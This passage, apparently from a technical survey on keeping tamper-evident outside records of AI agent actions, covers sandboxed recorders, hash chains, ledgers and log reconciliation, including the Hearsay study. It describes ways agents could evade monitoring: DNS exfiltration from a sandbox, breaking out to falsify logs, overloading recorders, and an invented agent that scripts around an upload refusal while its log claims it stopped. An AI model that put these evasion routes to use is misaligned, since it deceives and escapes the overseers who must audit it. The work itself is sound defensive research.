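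*ReVirt* (Dunlap, King and colleagues, 2002) moved the operating system into a virtual machine and placed the logger below it. Loggers of the time depended on the integrity of the operating system they recorded, and an intruder with administrator rights could change its kernel by writing directly to memory, loading a module or overwriting the kernel's image on disk. With ReVirt, an investigator could replay what happened before, during and after a break-in, even if the intruder had replaced the operating system. Logging added 0 to 8% overhead, and several months of logs fitted on one disk. Running inside a virtual machine added 13 to 58% overhead for work that used the kernel heavily.

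Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, described a trade-off in where to place a monitor. A monitor on the network is much harder to attack than one inside the computer, which an intruder can disable, but it collects far less detail. They put theirs beneath the guest virtual machine, where it could inspect the guest's memory. The monitor needed information about the guest's operating system to interpret raw memory as, for example, a list of running programs.

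This loss of meaning is worse with AI agents because judging an agent's action depends so much on why the agent took it. From the host, a connection to a code-hosting site looks much the same whether the agent is submitting a bug fix or leaking a customer list. The instruction that would distinguish the two is in the transcript, on the agent's side of the trust boundary. An operator can recover some of the content by decrypting traffic at a proxy, but the proxy then handles private data, and programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working. A host's record is therefore better for showing that data left, and when, than why it was sent.

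### Tracekit Box

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that records agents from the host. Ghosh developed it at Cygnux Labs, and the reported tests are the project's own. Each agent job runs in a small virtual machine, and the design divides everything into three trust domains:

- The *guest*, meaning the virtual machine, contains the agent and every program it starts. The design treats all of it as hostile, including the helper program that Tracekit Box installs there.
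- The *host* runs the controlling program and the network proxy. It also holds the real passwords and keys and the user's copy of the code. The design trusts it.
- The *signer* decides whether to allow an action and signs the record. It runs on the same computer as the host's programs, but the guest has no path to it. The design trusts the signer as well.

The virtual machine has no network card. Its only link to the host is a channel with three ports. One takes commands in, one takes web traffic out, and one delivers the start-up settings once and then closes. The agent can't look up a site's internet address (a DNS lookup) by itself. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding its messages in DNS lookups, which OpenAI's network filter did not cover.

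In the upload example, suppose the agent responds to the refusal by writing a script that contacts the storage service directly. In Tracekit Box, the attempt would proceed as follows:

1. The script has to ask the host's proxy for a connection, because the virtual machine has no other route to the network.
2. The proxy finds that the storage service is not on the list of permitted sites. It does not look up the address yet, since the lookup alone could carry data out in the name.
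3. The proxy asks the signer, which applies its policy and signs a decision before any connection opens.
4. If the signer allows the connection, it still waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. Nothing inside the virtual machine can give that approval.
5. If nobody approves, the proxy refuses the connection, and the signer adds a record of the refusal.

The proxy records the connection whatever program asked for it.

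Other exits work similarly. The agent's changes to the code leave the machine only as a patch, and the signer decides on each file before the host writes any of them. The guest holds placeholders instead of real keys. When a request goes to a site that may receive a key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, and the signer records the key's name and the site. The agent therefore can't take the key and use it elsewhere without the use being recorded.

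Some records can still fail to reach the signer. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses every later command and connection. If the host can't store a record that a reviewer would need, such as one of a key being used, it stops the virtual machine and adds a *gap record* with the number of lost entries and the reason. If the signer approved a command but can't record how it ended, the loss is less serious, so the gap record counts it and the machine keeps running. Gap records let a reader distinguish a lost record from a period when nothing happened, provided that the system can still write the gap record.

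#### Tests and a demonstration run

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which ran on real virtualization hardware. Among other things, they tested that the guest had no network interface, that the proxy held a connection to an unlisted site, that a real key reached only its permitted site, and that the finished record passed verification. Each check is a script that tries one representative case. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape. Anderson's panel warned that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

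Ghosh also publishes a demonstration run with 102 signed records. Forty-six record decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections, and another 46 record the outcomes. The remaining ten include the machine's settings, one use of a key, and two refusals. An operator typed the commands by hand and tried the exits one at a time, with no AI agent involved.

The two refusals show why an auditor has to know which component wrote each entry. In the first, the signer allowed a connection to an unlisted site, but the host then refused it because no person approved it. In the second, the host refused a connection to an internal address that cloud machines use to fetch settings and credentials, without requesting a decision from the signer. Both refusals appear as *observations*, which the signer signs but does not decide, so an auditor who counted refusals among the 46 decisions would miss them. The exported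 file contains only a keyed fingerprint of each observation's content, so a reader can confirm that the observation exists but can't read its details from that file alone.

The signatures also can't show that the job ran in a sandbox. The list of connections is complete because the virtual machine had no other route to the network, but a reader has to establish that separately. The verification program reports only that the host's software supplied the network records, and it marks the programs inside the virtual machine as "not covered".

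#### Limits

Tracekit Box records what crosses the edge of the virtual machine. If the host starts a script that runs a hundred commands inside it, the record contains one decision about a command, plus any connections the script made. For most encrypted sites, the proxy gets only the host, port and server name. It also can't track data after it passes through a permitted site. Ghosh gives the example of a public service for downloading Go packages, which fetches from whatever address a package's name contains. An agent could use it to send data to an address it chose, and the record would show an ordinary connection to a permitted service.

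Faults in the recorder can make its entries false even if the agent never touches the log. Tests that fed malformed input to the system's parsers found nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to another site while the record showed only the permitted site. An agent could have hidden the destination just by sending a request in an unusual format.

### Omega and the untrusted host

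Tracekit Box does not protect a record from whoever controls the host. This matters to a firm that rents its computers from a cloud provider, and to a customer who doubts the provider's records. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed for the case where the cloud host is the adversary. Omega puts the recorder inside the virtual machine with the agents.

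The machine is a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts and protects so that the host can neither read it nor change it undetected. Omega divides it into three privilege levels. A small monitor has the most privilege. The middle level contains the orchestrator, which checks the agents' calls, and the platform that handles storage and outside communication. The agents have the least privilege and no direct access to the network or storage. They must go through the orchestrator to query a model, use a tool or message another agent.

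Omega builds its log entries in the protected memory. They record when agents start and stop, the tasks given to them, their calls, the policy decisions and the results. The orchestrator reads each call before it is sent, including the tool's name and arguments, so it has information that a host watching encrypted connections would lack. For instance, it can check that an agent asked a payment tool to transfer 125 dollars, but it cannot observe what the payment service did with that request.

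Before relying on the log, a user can ask for an *attestation*, a hardware-signed report containing fingerprints of the software the machine loaded. If the fingerprints match the expected ones, the user knows which recorder is running. A match doesn't show that the recorder is free of faults, and Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes this test behaves as expected. Their formal proof of the attestation protocol shows, under its assumptions, that an accepted result came from a genuine Omega instance, but not that the log contains every event.

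Bodea and colleagues evaluated the Omega prototype without isolation between privilege levels or start-up checks on the software. Encrypted memory keeps the cloud host away from the log, but it doesn't separate programs inside the same virtual machine. Omega's privilege levels are supposed to keep the agents away from the recorder, but that protection is untested. Ghosh rejects monitors inside the guest virtual machine because a hostile program with administrator rights could kill or deceive them. To meet that objection, Omega needs the isolation that was left out of the evaluation.

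The security goals also exclude physical attacks, denial of service and *side channels*, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing. A hostile host could therefore end the record by switching the machine off, even if it could not forge one.

### Whether an outside recorder only moves the trust

All these designs replace trust in the agent's log with trust in something else, and an operator should be able to say exactly what that is. Tracekit Box requires trust in the host's operating system, the virtualization software and processor, the signer, the administrators and about 25,600 lines of the project's own code. Omega requires trust in the processor and graphics chip, their makers, and the privileged software inside the machine. Relying on a storage service's upload list requires trust in the service's staff and software.

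The new assumption can still be much weaker than the old one. Agents read web pages, bug reports and files written by strangers, and that text can steer them into actions their operators never wanted. A proxy processes some of the same material but does not follow instructions in it. Its job is narrow enough that testers can specify what it should do and search for inputs that make it do something else. The same recorder can also serve many agents, so operators don't have to repeat all of the testing whenever they change models, although a more capable model may find faults that earlier ones missed.

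With the log outside its virtual machine, the agent must also break out before it can falsify an entry. In the earlier calculation, a "blocked" entry in a writable log raised the odds of a real block from 9 to 1 to about 45 to 1. Suppose instead that the log is external, and that the agent breaks out in 1% of the cases where an upload gets through and always falsifies the entry after breaking out. If ordinary faults add another 0.1%, the probability of a false "blocked" entry for a successful upload is about 0.011. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.011, or 90, and the odds rise to 810 to 1.

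The 1% figure is illustrative and may be too low for the most capable agents. The OpenAI models in the July incident got past controls that their operator had relied on to isolate them. Operators should therefore treat the sandbox's strength as part of the evidence, and check who has attacked it, with what methods and how recently.

If an auditor thinks that the firm itself would write a false entry for 5% of the uploads that got through, the probability of a false entry rises to about 0.061, and the odds fall to about 146 to 1. A stronger sandbox can remove at most the 1% that comes from the agent.

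Ghosh states who could forge a record in each set-up of Tracekit Box. In the simplest set-up, the signer runs under the same user account as the host's controlling program. The agent can't forge a record, but any other process under that account could. If the signer has its own account, only someone with administrator rights or control of that account could forge a record. Adding a witness on another computer would expose later rewriting. All the records in the paper come from the simplest set-up.

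Anderson's remaining requirement was small size, and none of these systems clearly meets it. An operating system's core, virtualization software and a proxy are together far too large to test completely. Omega's small monitor comes closer, but the orchestrator that checks the agents' calls is a separate, larger program.

An operator who can't make the trusted part small can still avoid relying on a single assumption. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine may gain control of the host's log, but that does not give it access to the storage service's list of uploads. The firm's own administrators normally have no authority over that list either.

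## Protecting the outside record and handling gaps

Anyone who controls the disk that holds a log can delete entries from it, whether that is an agent that has broken out and taken control of the host or an administrator who wants an embarrassing entry gone. Cryptography can't prevent the deletion, but it can make it detectable if another party holds something to compare the log with.

### A chain of three entries

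A *hash function*, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A *hash chain* uses H to tie each entry to everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here is a log from a variant of the upload example in which the check let the file through. The starting value h₀ is public. The four-character fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

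| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload requested | h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1) = 3f9a |
| 2 | Check: allowed | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) = b07c |
| 3 | Upload completed | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) = 51de |

If someone changes entry 2 to "blocked" and leaves the fingerprints alone, a reader can detect the edit by recomputing h₂ and getting a value other than b07c. If someone deletes entry 3 together with its fingerprint, the two remaining entries still verify. A careful forger would change entry 2 to "blocked", replace entry 3 with "agent gave up", and recompute h₂ and h₃. The forger needs no secret to do this because H is public, and the new log verifies.

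| Change | Chain alone | Auditor holds h₃ | Auditor holds only h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 | Shows | Shows | Shows |
| Cut off entry 3 | Does not show | Shows | Does not show |
| Rewrite entries 2 and 3 with new fingerprints | Does not show | Shows | Does not show |

A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. It can't restore their original text, so someone has to keep a copy.

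Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested such changes on logs of 10,000 synthetic agent events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the chain alone exposed nine out of ten. It missed changes to the last event because their format stores each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. They also recorded ten rival versions of the log, each splitting from the original at a different point. Each version was internally consistent, so the chain exposed none of them. The verifier detected all ten when it compared them with fingerprints that the recorder had already placed on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

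### Keys that the recorder erases

A recorder can make forgery harder by adding a tag to each entry that only the holder of a secret key can compute. But an intruder who takes over the recorder gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap remedy, which is to change the key after every entry. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the procedure:

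1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A₀.
2. For entry j, the logging machine computes the chain's fingerprint and then a tag from that fingerprint and the current key, Aⱼ.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and overwrites the old one.
4. The trusted machine, which still has A₀, can later derive every key and check every tag.

H can't be run backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key A₅₀₁ but can't recover A₅₀₀. The intruder can delete any of the first 500 entries but can't write replacements that pass the check. A properly closed log ends with a closing entry, which also requires the key current at that point, so the intruder can't truncate the log to an earlier entry and close it there.

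Bellare and Yee named this property *forward integrity* in a 1997 technical report. It protects only entries written before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the intruder controls what the machine logs after that. They also note that detection depends on the logging machine eventually contacting the trusted machine.

The entries that record a break-in are the hardest to protect. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain that many loggers hold events in a queue briefly before processing them. An intruder who gains administrator rights in that time can alter the queue before the logger seals the events with a cryptographic tag. Their system, Nitro, computes the tag immediately inside the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, and then overwrites the key. Each processor core signs its own entries and keeps a running tag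 for them, and Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of that tag. An earlier system saved its tags unencrypted, which let an intruder delete recent entries and present an old tag as the latest.

Speed has long been an obstacle to tamper-evident logging. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier tamper-evident logger used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it recorded. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers under heavy stress and 2 to 10 times better on realistic work. Those tests recorded operating-system calls, which are far more numerous than an agent's tool calls. The overhead hardly matters for tool calls. Agent Flight Recorder used a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

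### Short proofs from a tree

To check one entry in a hash-chained log against a checkpoint, an auditor has to recompute the chain between them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB.

The saving comes from a *Merkle tree*. The log's keeper computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, then of each pair of pairs, until a single fingerprint, the *root*, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint. Suppose the log has eight entries and an auditor holds the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends:

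- entry 3 itself
- the fingerprint of entry 4
- the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2
- the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8

The auditor checks an entry by combining its fingerprint with several others in order and comparing the result with the root. This takes three extra fingerprints for a log of eight entries, four for sixteen, and about 27 for 80 million. The prototype processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures.

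The keeper can also prove that a new checkpoint extends an old one, with the same early entries in the same order. Without this proof, a dishonest keeper could keep two histories and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. But somebody has to ask for the proof. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they require whoever submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately. If the keeper knows nobody will examine a checkpoint, it can tamper with the events behind that checkpoint without risking detection.

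### Why a signed log is not enough

Vendors and operators can now easily seal an agent's log. But the seal, like any signature, covers only the entries that the recorder supplied, so it doesn't prove that the log is complete.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for signed agent transcripts in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an Internet-Draft that has not become a standard. They warn that nobody can detect changes made before signing. The draft also requires software that builds a record during a conversation to sign only at the end or at defined checkpoints. If the only signature comes at the end of a four-hour session, anyone who controls the recorder has up to four hours to alter the early entries.

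A hash chain can verify even when its entries are false, as it did for the 28 falsified records. Entries can also go missing without any tampering. When Zhao and colleagues put existing loggers under heavy load, those loggers lost between 31% and 98% of events, while Nitro lost almost none. A logger that drops 98% of events can still produce a valid hash chain over the other 2%. An agent could create such a load deliberately to hide an action, for example by first starting a program that opens thousands of files.

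Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals. If someone suppresses an event before the recorder seals a batch, nobody can detect the omission from the log alone.

### Before, during or after the act

The order of acting and recording determines what a failure between the two leaves behind.

| Timing | Effect on the agent | What a failure in between leaves |
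|---|---|---|
| Before: the act waits until the entry is safe elsewhere | A delay for each act | An entry for an act that may not have happened |
| During: the component that performs the act writes the entry and ships it later | Almost none | An act whose entry an intruder may still delete |
| Afterwards: another program collects the entry from a queue or file | None | An act whose entry an intruder may alter before collection |

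A recorder that writes first therefore needs a second entry for the outcome. Otherwise a reader could take an intention for a completed act.

For the other two timings, the number of entries at risk is the event rate multiplied by the delay before an entry is out of the intruder's reach:

| Delay | 1 event per second | 50 events per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 | 100 |
| 100 seconds | 100 | 5,000 |
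| 1 hour | 3,600 | 180,000 |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 4,320,000 |

A firm that copies its log to an archive every night is in the last row of the table just before each copy. Schneier and Kelsey call the interval between copies a "knob" that the system's designer sets according to how often they expect a break-in. If the connection to the trusted machine were fast and reliable, Schneier and Kelsey would send every entry as it occurs.

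Even if only two entries are at risk, however, they may be the ones an investigator needs. An agent that takes over a recorder chooses when to do so, and the last few seconds before the takeover are likely to contain the attack.

An operator can also send a batch after a fixed number of events. This limits how many unsent entries build up during a burst, but if batches contain 100 events and the agent stops acting after 99, those 99 stay exposed until it acts again. It is safer to send a batch when it reaches a set size or a set age.

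More frequent checkpoints usually cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. One checkpoint per 1,000 events would cost about $0.23, one per 100 events $2.30, and one per ten events $22.95. At one event per second, these rates would leave up to about 17 minutes, 100 seconds and 10 seconds of events exposed, respectively. On Ethereum itself, one checkpoint per 100 events would cost $6,885.

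### Airlock's ledger

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these timings, depending on whether an action can be undone. It runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another. All the agent's network and file requests go through the supervisor's machine, which records them. That machine chains the records, groups them into windows, and sends each window to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each entry includes the window's Merkle root and as many of its records as fit in 8 KiB.

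A connection can't be undone once it has left the machine, so Airlock opens a new HTTPS connection only after the ledger has confirmed its record. File accesses go ahead immediately, and their records follow with the next window, every two seconds by default. Plain HTTP requests and DNS lookups don't wait either.

In the upload example, if the agent's script contacts the storage service over HTTPS, the ledger records the destination before the script can send anything. If the agent later takes over the supervisor's machine, it can add entries to the ledger but can't remove that one. The agent would do better to hide the data in DNS lookups, as in the case OpenAI reported in September, and seize the supervisor before the window closes. At 50 records per second, about 100 records could be waiting by then, and around ten more could accumulate while the ledger replies. Nothing is guaranteed about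 records made after the takeover.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much time the ledger added to 12 benchmark tasks, running each task six times. Each new HTTPS connection waited 259 milliseconds on average, mostly for the ledger's reply. A task opened 14.6 new connections on average, so the waits added about 3.8 seconds per task. Recording file accesses added only 0.07 seconds. The ledger raised the average task time by 4%, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds.

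These figures come from a development board that imitates the required Arm security features in software, because no commercial processor had them yet. The evaluation covered function and speed, while the argument that the ledger is secure is based on analysis rather than attempts to break it.

### Numbering events so that omissions show

If an event was never entered in a hash chain, the chain has no gap to show that it is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a design for recording groups of agents, and is meant to make some of these omissions visible. It places recorders, called witnesses, at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers the events on its own channel.

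If the tool-call channel has entries 41, 42 and 44, a monitor can raise an alarm about the missing entry as soon as 44 arrives. Because each channel has its own count, the gap also shows that the missing event was a tool call. Without the numbers, someone who controlled the storage could drop the event before it entered the chain, and the remaining entries would look continuous.

The method works only if the witness numbered the event. It misses uploads that bypass the witness and events that a dishonest witness ignores. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organization. They propose comparing witnesses run by different organizations, whose records would disagree if one of them colluded.

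A missing number also goes unnoticed until a later one arrives, so a log that stops at 42 could mean that the agent is idle or that the recorder has failed. Airlock therefore writes a *heartbeat* record every ten seconds when nothing else happens, so if the heartbeats stop, recording has stopped too.

HANSARD also requires the operator, before the agents start, to publish a signed list of the channels that have a witness and the known channels that don't. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. Nobody has tested any of this. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system", and they leave open whether the overhead of recording at all five points would be acceptable under a real workload.

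### When recording fails

Disks fill up, networks go down and ledgers stop responding, so an operator has to decide in advance whether the agent stops or carries on when this happens.

Stopping the agent when the recorder fails would prevent it from acting unrecorded by breaking or overloading the recorder. But stopping can do damage, for instance if the agent is halfway through moving a database, and it would let anyone who can disrupt the recorder shut down the service.

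Existing designs differ on whether work continues when the outside record is unreachable. In Agent Flight Recorder, actions continue during a blockchain outage, and the period at risk grows until the connection returns. Airlock's HTTPS rule does the opposite, so a ledger outage would probably halt most agents, which need new connections to reach their models. Schneier and Kelsey leave open whether a machine starting a log should keep recording while it waits for the trusted machine's reply, but in high-security uses they would have it wait. Tracekit Box decides by type of record and writes a gap record for what it loses.

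Deciding by the type of act seems the most defensible policy, because the damage from an unrecorded act depends on whether anyone can discover and reverse it later.

| Act | If the recorder fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, outgoing email or new connection | Hold it | Nobody can take it back |
| Edit to a file with saved earlier versions | Continue and mark the gap | A reviewer can compare the versions later |
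| Stop command or withdrawal of a permission | Carry it out at once and record it afterwards | Waiting would leave the agent running |

Operators who apply a "no record, no action" rule to everything can easily overlook the last row. A full disk could then prevent someone from stopping the agent, because the stop couldn't be recorded.

A useful gap marker records when the gap started and ended, which channels it affected, its cause, the number of lost events if known, and the actions the operator still allowed. The operator should also set a maximum gap length, after which the agent stops. An auditor can't support a claim about every action during the gap unless another complete record covers that period.

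### An operator who rewrites the record

The agent can't reach the outside record, but the operator usually owns the machine that holds it. An operator with the signing key can rebuild the whole chain and sign it again. Checkpoints help against this only if they are stored where the operator can't change them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to keep outside records. For a firm's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that already trust the same auditor can use a timestamping service, which signs a record's fingerprint together with the time, or a public log that both accept. A blockchain is worth the extra cost when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

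Logs can also protect each other. In a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, two machines exchange the latest fingerprints of their logs, and each records the other's in its own log. Someone who wants to change an entry made before the exchange without detection then has to alter both logs. A firm running AI agents could exchange fingerprints with a supplier whose agents work with its own.

A dishonest operator can still alter entries before the first checkpoint, or delay the checkpoint until they have finished. An outsider who watches for late checkpoints would notice the delay. The operator can also "lose" the entries, leaving a fingerprint that proves a log existed but not what it contained. Airlock limits this loss by putting records in the ledger along with their root. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a signer can also claim that someone stole the key, or dispute the time of signing, unless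 an independent service has confirmed when the record was registered.

None of these measures exposes an event that the operator never recorded, which still takes a record from another writer.

### Privacy and retention

A fuller record is better evidence, but it also puts the people in it at greater risk. Birkholz and colleagues note that agent transcripts can contain passwords that users paste into prompts, customer data that tools return, and inferences about a user's health or political opinions. Hiding the text is not always enough, because tool names and timings can also reveal what someone was doing.

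Laws and industry standards often set a minimum period for keeping logs. According to one survey, the EU AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, the payment card industry's standard requires 12 months, and US federal agencies must keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. The survey recommends keeping agent records for at least 12 months. Data protection law, by contrast, favours deleting personal data once it is no longer needed.

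Operators can ease the conflict by keeping fingerprints longer than content. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping them for years, because fingerprints take little space and six months is short compared with the time an intrusion can go unnoticed or a lawsuit can last. After the content is gone, operators can still use the fingerprint to authenticate a copy that somebody else kept, but not to recover what the entry contained. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets a keeper delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

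Encryption can limit who reads what remains. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But it derives these keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can read every event in that batch. Destroying a single event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys would satisfy the EU's data protection law.

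The measures against a dishonest operator can make deletion harder. Nobody can remove the copies of records in Airlock's ledger, which include file requests and connection destinations that may identify people. An operator who expects deletion requests could put only fingerprints in the permanent ledger and leave the encrypted content with a second custodian who can delete it. The recorder should also mix a secret random value into each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could guess the content of a short entry, such as an email address, and check the guess against the fingerprint.

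## Comparing the system's log with the outside record

Once an operator has an outside record that nobody can quietly change, someone still has to compare it with the agent's own log. Accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statement by ticking off the payments that appear in both, then looking for an explanation of each payment that appears in only one. An operator can reconcile an agent's log the same way, using a short program for most of the work.

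### The procedure

1. Choose the kind of event and the period, and split both records into *units*, the smallest entries worth matching. For emails, a unit could be one delivery. For a coding agent, it could be one piece of the model's text, one tool call or one tool result.
2. Match the units on details that both writers captured separately, such as the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. Use each entry only once, because otherwise one recorded approval could cover two emails.
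3. List the units that appear only in the outside record. These are possible omissions from the system's log.
4. List the units that appear only in the system's log. These may be fabrications, or rewrites of something that the outside record holds in its original form.
5. Set aside any differences covered by a list of exemptions, which the auditor must fix before reading the records.
6. Investigate the rest, using a third source if there is one.

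Step 3 can't reveal an approval the harness invented, and step 4 can't reveal a refusal it left out. A rewrite usually appears on both lists, with the original text on one and the changed text on the other.

Exemptions are necessary because the two records differ even when nobody has tampered with them. A harness writes headers, step counts and error messages that never pass through an outside recorder. The auditor has to list the exemptions before comparing the records, because an auditor who has already seen the differences can explain any of them away by adding another exemption.

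An exemption should also depend on an entry's type or position, not its wording. Dai and colleagues, whose Hearsay study is the main test of this method, drafted an exemption that used set phrases to recognize error messages the aider harness prints into its log. Anyone could have hidden a false entry by including those phrases in it. Before use, they replaced this draft with a rule that exempts a message only if the same text appears in a later request to the model, where the outside recorder captured it.

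### An invented example

Suppose the agent in the upload example runs with a recorder between its harness and the model, and the recorder keeps a copy of everything that passes. After the session, an auditor puts the two records side by side:

| | Outside record | System's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: upload customers.csv | Call: upload customers.csv | Match |
| 2 | Tool result: "blocked" | Tool result: "blocked" | Match |
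| 3 | Call: run send.py | | Outside record only |
| 4 | Tool result: "1 file sent" | | Outside record only |
| 5 | Model: "I sent the file with a script" | | Outside record only |
| 6 | | Model: "The check refused, so I stopped" | System's log only |
| 7 | | "Session closed, 1 call" | System's log only, exempt |

The auditor's list exempts row 7 because the harness always writes a closing line after the last message. That line's count of one call is wrong, but the exemption means the auditor won't check it.

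Rows 3 and 4 are omissions. Rows 5 and 6 both give the model's final message, so something most likely rewrote it. The log could instead have lost one message and separately gained another, but either way its record of the final message is false.

The comparison doesn't show whether the file left the company, because a script can print "1 file sent" without sending anything. The auditor still needs the storage service's list of uploads.

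The outside record can also be wrong. In some of the Hearsay runs, the model produced tool calls with malformed arguments. The cline harness repaired and logged them, but the outside recorder could not read them and kept no record of them. In another run, a log full of unusual characters crashed the recorder's programs.

### How Hearsay was set up

Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses, of which three are products that programmers use (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Every harness attempted fourteen programming tasks twice each, with a limit of seven minutes. Eight tasks used small made-up repositories to reproduce faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from open-source Python projects.

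That makes 140 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the driving model. Dai and colleagues repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

Two programs outside the harness recorded every run. A proxy at the model connection logged each request from the harness and each reply from the model. Another program, in the environment where the agent worked, logged the processes that started and the files that changed. Both wrote to one append-only *ledger*, with a hash chain and timestamps from a public service. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was also the harness's only way onto the network, and no connection succeeded by any other route.

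Ordinary deployments have no such ledger. In the study's audit of sixteen agent frameworks, thirteen kept no log meant for outside checking. The other three wrote their own append-only logs, and one of them also computed its log's checksum. A language model did the audit and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another company, also found no framework that met the standard. Its verdicts differed from the first model's only on aider, which it gave partial credit, and people who rechecked that verdict agreed with the first model. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

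Comparing aider's logs with the ledger exposed all 28 false logs. In 14 of them aider had omitted a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it had added an invented statement that every test had passed. A hash chain that the harness computes over its own log can't replace this comparison, because it verified on all 28.

### How well readers do without a second record

Reading the log carefully takes less work than building a recorder, so Dai and colleagues measured how often a reader notices a change. They altered each of 115 logs from the Claude runs in one place, by removing, rewriting or adding a unit. They kept improving the script that made the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers then judged altered and unaltered logs one at a time.

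| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner E1 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 49% | 5% | 9.3 |
| Examiner E2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Examiner E3 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 49% | 20% | 2.4 |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 3.8 |

The likelihood ratios come from the unrounded rates. E2 found the most alterations, but mainly because it tended to flag any log as altered, so its verdict is the weakest evidence.

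Even E1's flags would be weak evidence in practice, where false logs are presumably much rarer than in the test. If 10 logs in 1,000 were false, E1 would flag about 5 of them along with about 52 accurate ones, so only about one flagged log in twelve would be false.

With the log, the three examiners correctly identified the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, against 17% or less with only the final code. But they overstated how much of their evidence was *corroborated*, meaning that it came from something other than the agent's own words. E1 marked 87% of the passages it quoted as corroborated, E2 96% and E3 94%. A mechanical check of who wrote each passage found that only 69%, 41% and 48% were. An auditor who asks a model whether its conclusion is well supported should expect too favourable an answer.

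Readers had the most trouble with missing entries, as expected from the proof that a log with an omission can look the same as an honest one. For the false logs that aider had written, Dai and colleagues asked E1 and E3 directly whether each was faithful. E1 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. E3 did worse, calling 8 of the 14 unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones.

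The invented sentence was easier to spot because it mentioned a test run and the log contained no output from one. E1 objected to it in all 14 logs and E3 in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, E1 quoted the same sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. So a reviewer who asks a model to summarize a log may get a summary that includes a false entry, even if the model would have doubted that entry if asked about it directly.

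### What the comparison found

The comparison program looks for each ledger unit in the harness's log, then for each log unit in the ledger. For each log format, it needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to split the log into units, plus the exemptions. The rest of the code, including the recorders, is about 230 lines.

The program found 98 of the changes in the 115 altered logs that the readers had judged. In that test it could also use the unaltered copy of each log, which an auditor wouldn't have. In the tests below, it read one log at a time.

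| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with the full list |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

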